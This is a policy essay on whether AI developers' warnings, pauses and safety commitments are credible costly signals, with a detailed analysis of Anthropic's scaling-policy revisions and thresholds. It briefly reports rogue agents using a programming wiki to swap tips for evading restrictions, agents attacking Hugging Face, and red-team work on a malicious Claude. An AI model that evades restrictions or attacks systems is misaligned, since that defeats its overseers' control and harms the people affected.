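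Even if a developer proved that it was sincere, the danger would still be uncertain, because a developer can sacrifice a great deal for a mistaken belief. A developer that delays a harmless and useful model to prove its good faith also imposes a loss on itself and its customers. Similarly, in Spence's example, if the two kinds of worker are equally common, all of them would be better off without signalling.

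### Why asking for rules on everyone proves less

A developer risks less than it seems to when it calls for a common rule. Suppose Alder would lose 4 units from a three-month delay if it delayed alone, but only 1 if the law made every developer wait, because its customers would have nowhere else to go. If Alder's call gives such a law a 10 percent chance of passing, its expected loss from making the call is 0.1 units. Sincere and insincere developers would both make the call, but only a sincere one would delay alone.

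A company's call for an industry-wide pause is even weaker evidence that it believes in the danger when that company is ahead. Suppose the pause would cost the leader 3 in postponed sales but save it 4 by stopping rivals from catching up. The leader would gain 1 from the pause even if nobody believed its warning, so an insincere leader would ask for one even if it expected officials to doubt its sincerity. A useful check is whether the company would want the measure if there were no danger.

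Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". This makes the plan easier for companies and officials to accept, but it also means a company's support reveals little about what it believes.

A common rule can still be good policy. A sincere developer could well prefer one, since delaying alone leaves its rivals free to continue. But asking for a rule may not prove the developer's good faith, so it may also have to prove that separately. For that reason, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is better evidence of good faith than its essays, provided outsiders can establish that Anthropic chose to wait and was not, say, short of chips.

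### Choosing which test results to publish

Other people can check a test result, but not a forecast. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* draws a similar distinction between models of cheap talk and models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but not lie.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used a seller of apples to show what buyers infer from silence. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are in it. If the seller promises at least six, buyers can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, they can infer that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product. The buyer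 assumes that anything the salesman holds back is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

If a developer is trying to sell a model, and everyone knows the developer ran a biology test on it, officials should therefore treat silence about the result as a sign of the worst possible score. But Milgrom noted that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know," which few people outside an AI company can do.

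Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information. Silence might mean bad news or no news, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

A developer can hide many more bad test results when officials are unsure whether it ran the test. Suppose a test scores a model's danger from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and officials think there is an even chance that the developer ran it. A developer that wants to look safe will publish any score below about 59 and hide the rest. Officials who hear nothing will estimate the danger at about 59, an average over developers that never ran the test and developers that are hiding a bad score. If officials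 are 90 percent sure that the developer ran the test, it can hide only scores above 76. At 99 percent, it can hide only scores above 91, and if officials are certain, it gains nothing by hiding any score.

A developer asking for a slowdown has the opposite temptation, to publish alarming results and keep quiet about reassuring ones. Alder's 3 odd runs had a likelihood ratio of 3, because 30 percent of dangerous models would produce them, compared with 10 percent of harmless ones. Suppose Alder ran ten independent tests with those same percentages and published only the most alarming result. A dangerous model would produce at least one alarming result 97 percent of the time and a harmless model 65 percent of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. Officials who don't know whether Alder ran one test or ten cannot tell which ratio applies, even if every figure Alder published is correct.

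Alder could fix much of this by publishing its list of tests before running them, since officials would then know which results to expect. Incidents are harder to handle because nobody can list them in advance. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, researchers found that it had not disclosed an earlier episode. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rogue agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, using it as a message board to swap tips for evading restrictions. Before the researchers found this, outsiders had no reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's silence because they did not know there was anything to disclose.

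### Four kinds of costly signal, and a quarrel at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied costly signals to AI. It used four categories from political science that Quek (2021) set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be damaging to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate models. A sunk cost is one the signaller accepts from the start, such as building a large testing facility. Installment costs fall due later, as when a data centre has to keep accounting for the use of its chips. A reducible cost is one the signaller pays up front but can partly recover, depending on what it does afterwards. CSET's examples include investing in interpretable models.

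A binding promise penalizes a company only if the company breaks it. It therefore distinguishes a sincere company from an insincere one only if the penalty exceeds what an insincere company could gain by breaking the promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they find two weaknesses in such promises. First, a penalty that deters a country today may look trivial once AI has made that country far stronger. Second, intentions can change, as new people take charge or the same people come to want something else.

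Both problems apply to companies. If advanced AI raises the profit from breaking a promise from 2 to 20, a loss of 5 from embarrassment will no longer deter a company. A company can also gain new managers and shareholders who never made the promise. Anthropic has already dropped a pledge to pause under certain conditions, which it made when it was much smaller.

CSET's case study of commercial AI praised Anthropic for sending a different kind of signal by holding back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper counted the delay as an installment cost and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. The paper also criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that the chatbot may have triggered, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from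 OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

Anthropic's delay was better evidence than a statement would have been, but it is hard to say how much better. What a delay reveals about a company's beliefs depends on what the company expected to lose when it decided to wait. Anthropic's sacrifice looks large because ChatGPT's later success made being first look extremely valuable. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" among the things to consider about a signal, meaning how easily someone can send it without doing what it is supposed to show. A company whose product is not ready can easily claim to be holding it back out of caution.

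The paper caused trouble because one of its authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Altman reprimanded her in an email and tried to remove her, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. Futurism reports that he complained the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. That November, Toner and other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within five days, after most of the staff protested. Axios (2023) called the paper one source of tension between Altman and the board, so it doesn't fully explain his dismissal.

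The quarrel illustrates the paper's subject. A director of OpenAI who praises OpenAI reveals nothing, because any director might do so. Toner's praise of a competitor was more credible to outsiders because she had no obvious reason to offer it unless she meant it, and Altman's reaction showed that it could hurt her.

### The charges of capture and hype

Critics accuse developers that warn about their own products of regulatory capture, which would bring the developers helpful rules, and of hype, which would bring them publicity. In the worked example, the rules and publicity together make up the gain of 2 that even an insincere developer gets from being believed.

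In October 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. The policy analyst Adam Thierer made a similar criticism in July 2026, after the employees' petition on pacing. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), Thierer called it outrageous for America's two leading AI companies to seek global constraints on the whole sector, and argued that a global pacing body would leave America more vulnerable without constraining China.

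The case for suspicion rests largely on Anthropic's commercial position. Karpf observes that in September 2026 the company was winning the AI race, had managed two consecutive profitable quarters, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. Karpf writes of Amodei, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf adds that Anthropic wants governments to impose tests and audits that it has already adopted. Anthropic would have to spend little to comply with such a rule, and less than its competitors.

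Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states. Those efforts are good evidence that OpenAI's public warnings are a poor guide to what it will accept. But they don't fit well with the capture theory, which predicts that a large developer will welcome audits that smaller companies can't afford. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, conceded that it did not have such a policy yet.

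In 2025 Amodei replied to Sacks that California's frontier law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a fair answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but not to Karpf's concern about Anthropic's advantage over large rivals as well as small ones. Supporters of the July petition replied more broadly that they were asking the government to do something no company could do alone. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky mocked this as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". His criticism would be decisive if one company could remove the danger by stopping, but it is weaker if rivals would carry on.

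The accusation that AI developers' warnings are hype became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public and published a 244-page report on it. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first. TPI Media Group reported a mix of alarm and scepticism, and noted that Anthropic's business benefits when it promotes awe of its technology, which would also make its shares more attractive.

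Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is ambiguous evidence for its warning, because the company gave up some sales but gained enormous attention and kept important customers. The security flaws that Mythos found are better evidence, because the people who maintain the software can check whether they exist, so Anthropic could not easily have invented them. Sceptics can still question how much damage such a model would do in practice.

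Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, made a different version of the charge. She says that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that present systems do, and that the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Anthropic's critics point out that criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and, recently, to steal Mexican government data. A company that used safety mainly as a brand might well prefer to talk about distant dangers, since nobody can yet hold it responsible for them, but a company that sincerely expected a catastrophe would also talk about it a great deal.

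Warnings can also hurt a developer more than the hype theory implies. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce barred non-American nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later, and that the department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. Anthropic did not choose this loss, so it is weak evidence of what the company believed at the time. But any developer that saw it now has reason to expect that if it talks about danger, officials may restrict its product. That makes alarming publicity less attractive to a company only pretending to be worried.

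If sincere and insincere developers would issue the same warning, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and officials should leave their view of the danger unchanged. So even if critics are entirely right about a developer's profit motive, the motive only cancels the evidence that the warning would otherwise have provided. Several critics wrongly treat it as evidence that the developer's models are safe. Officials still have to judge the test results and incidents on their merits.

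### Warnings from people with less to gain

An employee who speaks against their company's interest avoids part of this problem. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic. Nolan reports that he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and would soon have systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

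Resigning is a costly signal because a departing researcher gives up a high salary and any unvested shares, and Anthropic was about to go public. Coxon also criticised both companies, so the warning is hard to explain as an advertisement for either. Someone who is already wealthy or has another job waiting gives up less, though, and a public resignation also brings attention.

In any large company, a few people will be alarmed whatever the evidence shows, and employees who are content rarely announce that they are staying. One resignation is therefore weak evidence of danger unless such departures would be much rarer at a company whose models were safe. Coxon's work on pretraining would have given him a close view of how quickly models were improving, but knowing that is weaker evidence about whether anyone can control them.

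Evan Hubinger, who works on control directly and backed Coxon, wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", Axios reports. Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same week, which suggests that Pachocki was not thinking only of sales. However, both men stayed in their jobs and their employers were saying similar things, so they risked much less than Coxon did.

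### Evaluators inside the company

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei offered to let outsiders check Anthropic's claims by embedding evaluators from an organisation such as METR in the company. They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Nolan reports that the evaluators are to have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. OpenAI made a similar promise the same month.

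Evaluators who work inside the company can see evidence that is hidden from outsiders, such as how many tests it ran, whether it left out the reassuring ones, and whether a six-week delay was voluntary. Once officials know that these evaluators would report a serious incident, they can again treat silence as evidence that none has occurred.

Letting evaluators in can also be a better signal than a delay, because it hurts a company with something to hide much more than an honest one. Suppose a damaging report would make any developer lose 4 units, and evaluators would have grounds to write one about 10 percent of honest developers and 80 percent of dishonest ones. The expected loss is 0.4 units for an honest developer and 3.2 for a dishonest one. If letting evaluators in makes a developer's warnings believable, and that is worth 2 units to the developer, only the honest one will do it. Unlike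 a delay, this requires the honest developer to give up little.

But if weak evaluators would expose only 40 percent of dishonest developers, the expected loss from admitting them drops to 1.6, and dishonest developers will let them in too. This is why Karpf's objections matter. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn as much, the money will come from people deeply invested in Anthropic, and if they earn far less, they will eventually apply to work there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal, and quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is neither meaningfully independent nor sufficiently staffed, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

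Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to, under threat of heavy fines. That requirement matters because it prevents a bank from sending its supervisors home after a critical report.

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, spent three weeks inside Anthropic earlier that year, imagining what a malicious Claude could get away with. Frontier models turned out to be "comically bad" at key parts of what this would require, and so could not yet do meaningful damage. The finding did not support the more urgent warnings about AI, which is mildly encouraging about the evaluator's independence, but it was also acceptable to a company that sells Claude. A report that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private would be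 a much better test of that independence.

Anthropic said its commitment to permanent access applied immediately. Amodei wants governments to make other frontier developers match it, but by early December no new law required them to. Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's both remained voluntary. A rival can still refuse evaluators by citing trade secrets, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether that is the real reason.

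## Promising in advance to stop at a danger threshold

A developer whose model has produced an alarming result has to argue all at once about what the result means, why it is raising the alarm and who should bear the burden of responding. It could avoid some of these arguments by agreeing with others on what would count as alarming before anyone has such a model. Such an agreement can include if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability threshold.

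Suppose Alder and Birch agree in January that both will postpone training for three months if either company's newest model copies its code to an outside server in more than 2 of 400 test runs. In June, Alder's model does so 3 times. Birch's engineers may think the model misread an instruction, but they helped choose the threshold. Birch's managers have less reason to suspect Alder's motives, because in January nobody knew whose model would cross it first. Birch would still gain as much from launching on schedule, but it would now have to break its promise to do so.

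In September 2023 Anthropic publicly made a version of this promise without waiting for a rival to sign, hoping that others would follow. In February 2026 it withdrew the central part.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the original promise as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels. If the safeguards fell behind the models, Anthropic would have to pause. It specified the safeguards for Levels 2 and 3 in detail but left Level 4 and above largely undefined, expecting to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

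In 2026, Anthropic described four ways it had expected the policy to work. Its staff would build safeguards faster because they would treat them as a condition of launching a model. Other developers would adopt similar policies, which might grow into industry standards or laws. When a model crossed an important threshold, Anthropic would protect its own model and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. And by the time the necessary safeguards became too demanding for one company, the danger would be clear enough for governments to help.

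Anthropic could enforce the internal rule by itself. But to persuade others with a threshold, it had to be able to tell when a model had crossed one.

### Why the thresholds persuaded so few people

Parts of the plan worked. The policy pushed Anthropic to develop better filters for weapons-related content, and the Level 3 protections proved affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

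The attempt to build agreement about the risks mostly failed. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because models clearly came close to them but nobody could say definitively whether the models had crossed them. This "zone of ambiguity," which Anthropic described in biology, left it with only a weak case for action by the whole industry.

The policy's caution contributed to that weakness. Taking precautions whenever a model might have crossed a threshold is a sensible rule for a company's own products, but "we cannot rule it out" is a poor argument to a rival that has never accepted the rule.

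Anthropic said it also changed course because governments had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth, and because discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. It had hoped that concern would grow as models crossed thresholds, but it now expects persuading governments to be a long-term project.

The remaining reason was that a company acting alone may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND's highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

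Only this last problem could have turned the promise into an open-ended halt. A company can tolerate an ambiguous threshold if the precaution is practical, as Anthropic had shown in May 2025. If the precaution is impossible, a company that keeps its word must stop indefinitely over a danger it cannot prove, while its rivals carry on. Anthropic says it could have avoided this by defining the Level 4 and Level 5 safeguards to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

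### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the company's commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that society cares about the total risk from all developers. It said that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

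It also stopped listing specific controls for future models. Developers should instead make a strong argument that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

Anthropic kept its promise to maintain the Level 3 protections or something at least as strong. It also kept a senior official responsible for the policy and a way for staff to report violations anonymously.

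Version 3.0 replaces the pledge with separate accounts of what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens and what it recommends for the whole industry. These can differ greatly. For AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that its models would not make even a user backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In its own plan for that threshold, Anthropic mostly commits to effort rather than to that result. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish what it finds.

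Anthropic added three ways for outsiders to follow that effort. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it defends going ahead partly by arguing that rivals pose similar risks, it must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in numbered claims, including that severe misalignment of a kind the company has failed to notice is very unlikely.

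The second addition is a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for getting past its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses through its bug-bounty programme. That goal was demanding and easy to check, but it didn't require Anthropic to make any sacrifice that depended on what competitors did.

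Finally, outside experts must review a risk report if the public version omits important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model, broadly one that could greatly accelerate AI research. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish their conclusions.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy lists the situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its competitors.

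| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' protection against risk, and to delay until it can |
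| There is strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises to delay covers a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell whether its rivals are careful. Because the American frontier developers are so close together, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that it is alone. One secretive competitor is enough to keep the second promise from applying. The promises are therefore weakest in the conditions Anthropic is most likely to face.

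Anthropic softened this in version 3.1, in April 2026, by adding that it might also pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic is still free to pause, as it always was, but the policy doesn't oblige it to in those cases.

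Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes a November share-sale filing in which Anthropic says it is considering another revision to ensure that humans stay in control of developing frontier models.

Anthropic's main rivals had made their promises conditional before Anthropic did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It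 presents some measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same.

OpenAI's clause requires safeguards unless certain conditions are met, whereas Anthropic's appendix lets the company proceed and requires restraint only under certain conditions. The difference matters when nobody knows what a rival is doing. OpenAI has to confirm the rival's conduct before it lowers its safeguards, so uncertainty should leave them in place. Anthropic has no duty to delay in the same situation. If every developer adopted Anthropic's version and none could verify the others' safeguards, they could all keep their promises as written without any of them slowing down.

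### How Anthropic reached a threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

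Under version 3.4, a developer can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained pace it had seen without significant help from AI. This second route counts only if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

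In August, Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR, which reviewed the private version, calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

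METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company that had promised to stop at that threshold might therefore have had to stop over models that both it and its reviewer considered low-risk. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

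METR also made a broader assessment of Anthropic's progress up to October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times that pace. If the error bars kept that relative size, the central estimate would have to fall to about 1.3 to rule out a doubling, or rise to about 3.1 to rule out anything less. Between those points, a company that wanted to continue and a critic who wanted it to stop could both cite the same measurement.

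People did read it differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

On November 2, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published a safety document saying that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. The next day, it told prospective shareholders in a second filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because the safety document concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

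A good reason to let expectations count is that the research behind a model is over by the time its benchmark scores show that progress has sped up. Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder for an outsider to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

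Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but it makes it especially hard to persuade people with this threshold. The best proof that AI is accelerating AI research may include details of how to do it, so sharing the evidence that would convince Birch to slow down might also speed up Birch's research.

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner reports that the company said it was "evaluating the implications", and found no separate announcement in its newsroom. Twenty days later, Amodei disclosed the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz reports that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the pretraining delay if needed. These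 steps may slow Anthropic more than the old policy did, but a rival can't use them to predict what Anthropic will do next time.

### Precise thresholds and relevant ones

A threshold has to be precise enough to bind a company, so that outsiders can tell when the company has crossed it, and it has to correspond to the danger to be worth obeying. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is precise, but a harmless model can cross it and a dangerous one might not. A threshold like "able to help a novice make a biological weapon" is close to the real danger, but competent people can argue for months about whether a model meets it.

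Suppose Alder would lose 10 units by pausing and 15 units' worth of trust by openly breaking its promise to pause. If the threshold is a test score that anyone can check, Alder pauses. If the threshold is a matter of judgement and outsiders could establish a breach only half the time, the expected penalty drops to 7.5 units and Alder carries on. The same vague threshold can still enforce a less burdensome precaution, such as stronger filters that would lose Alder 2 units, because 2 is less than 7.5. This fits Anthropic's experience with an ambiguous biology threshold, which was enough to bring in the Level 3 safeguards but would have been a weak basis for a halt.

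The precise threshold has its own drawback, because the test can misclassify models. Suppose Alder will build 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, and the test flags 10 of the dangerous ones and 15 of the other 80. Alder would pause 25 times, 15 of them needlessly, and would still release 10 dangerous models. After a few needless pauses, its engineers would reasonably ask for a better test.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, because such tests might miss new dangers or be too strict. It dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety buffer between its models and a threshold, because the science of testing could not support such an exact figure. It allowed longer intervals between full rounds of testing, because the three-month schedule had encouraged frequent tests over thorough ones. It also downgraded a threshold for AI that could copy itself and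 survive independently, after deciding that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require Level 3 safeguards.

Each change had a sensible rationale, and most left more to Anthropic's judgement. In May 2025, when it first applied Level 3, the company narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic was deciding how much security it would itself have to provide.

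In later revisions, Anthropic made a definition more exact but not much easier to apply. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model could replace one of the world's few leading specialists, perhaps some hundreds of people, for a team with millions of dollars and recently trained PhDs. This describes the danger far better than the earlier wording about models that "significantly help" such teams, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would show whether a model meets the threshold.

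A company can ease the trade-off by using a precise early warning to trigger a modest step, such as an outside review, and saving the expensive precaution for a threshold that follows the danger more closely. Anthropic's current policy partly does this, since crossing the research threshold can make external review compulsory. But the policy has no later threshold at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its rivals do.

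### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic probably did not break its commitment in the literal sense, because it publicly restructured its responsible scaling policy before it reached the higher safety levels. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

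This defence also weakens the original promise. Promising in advance is meant to constrain a company when stopping becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge just as that was becoming a real possibility. Its 2025 policy already set a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research and specified the safeguards required. If that policy had remained in force, Anthropic might have had to halt training after the determination of November 2026. Rivals who had read the escape clause were also right to treat the promise as weaker than it sounded, which made it less likely to persuade them.

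*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes a more convincing case for the change. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. A promise that a company can't keep misleads governments into believing it will stop, so they may prepare less. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

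The withdrawal should still lower an outsider's confidence in Anthropic's future promises, though not to zero. Suppose an official thought there was a 70 percent chance that Anthropic was a company that keeps difficult promises whenever it reasonably can. Suppose also that such a company would have withdrawn this pledge 40 percent of the time, because circumstances had changed, and that an opportunistic company would have withdrawn it 90 percent of the time. After the withdrawal, the official's estimate should fall to about 51 percent. Anthropic's next promise would have to be easier to verify, or more damaging to break, to be as convincing as this one was.

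Anthropic's record since then does not clearly support either side. Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes does not. In November, Amodei also made a new promise, in a parenthesis, that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not name a test result that would convince the company of this, or anyone outside it who could declare that it was time to stop.

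## Deciding whether to hold back alone

Anthropic said it withdrew its pledge to pause partly because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful company stopped. Some critics think Anthropic overrates this problem, and others think it should stop anyway. Much depends on how rivals react to unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows, pauses or withholds its work while the others remain free to continue.

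### What rivals can do while one company waits

A company that holds back alone can lose customers to rivals that sell better models. The lost revenue could make it harder to attract the investors who pay for chips. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models may also leave. Rivals may then build the capability the company withheld and release it with weaker safeguards, exposing the public to the same danger slightly later and with less protection.

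When Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, it conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one but would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

Suppose one developer, Alder, is on course to build a dangerous capability in 12 months and its rival, Birch, in 15. If Alder pauses for six months, it will get there in month 18, but Birch will still get there in month 15. The pause delays the capability's arrival by three months, the length of Alder's lead, and a longer pause would add nothing unless Birch slowed down too. If Birch paused instead, there would be no delay, because Alder would still get there in month 12. This calculation slightly understates the effect of Alder's pause, since rivals copy the leader's methods and may slow down when they have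 less to copy.

Leads are short in practice, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety work. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that companies can reduce the risk by monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous, but only if they are ahead. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. That is a reason to save a lead for the most dangerous period, but the lead improves safety only if the company eventually uses it.

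### How Gan models the race

Li Gan's economic model quantifies this problem for three equal companies developing AI that surpasses human scientists. At full speed, each company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Progress accelerates because better models help with the research, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

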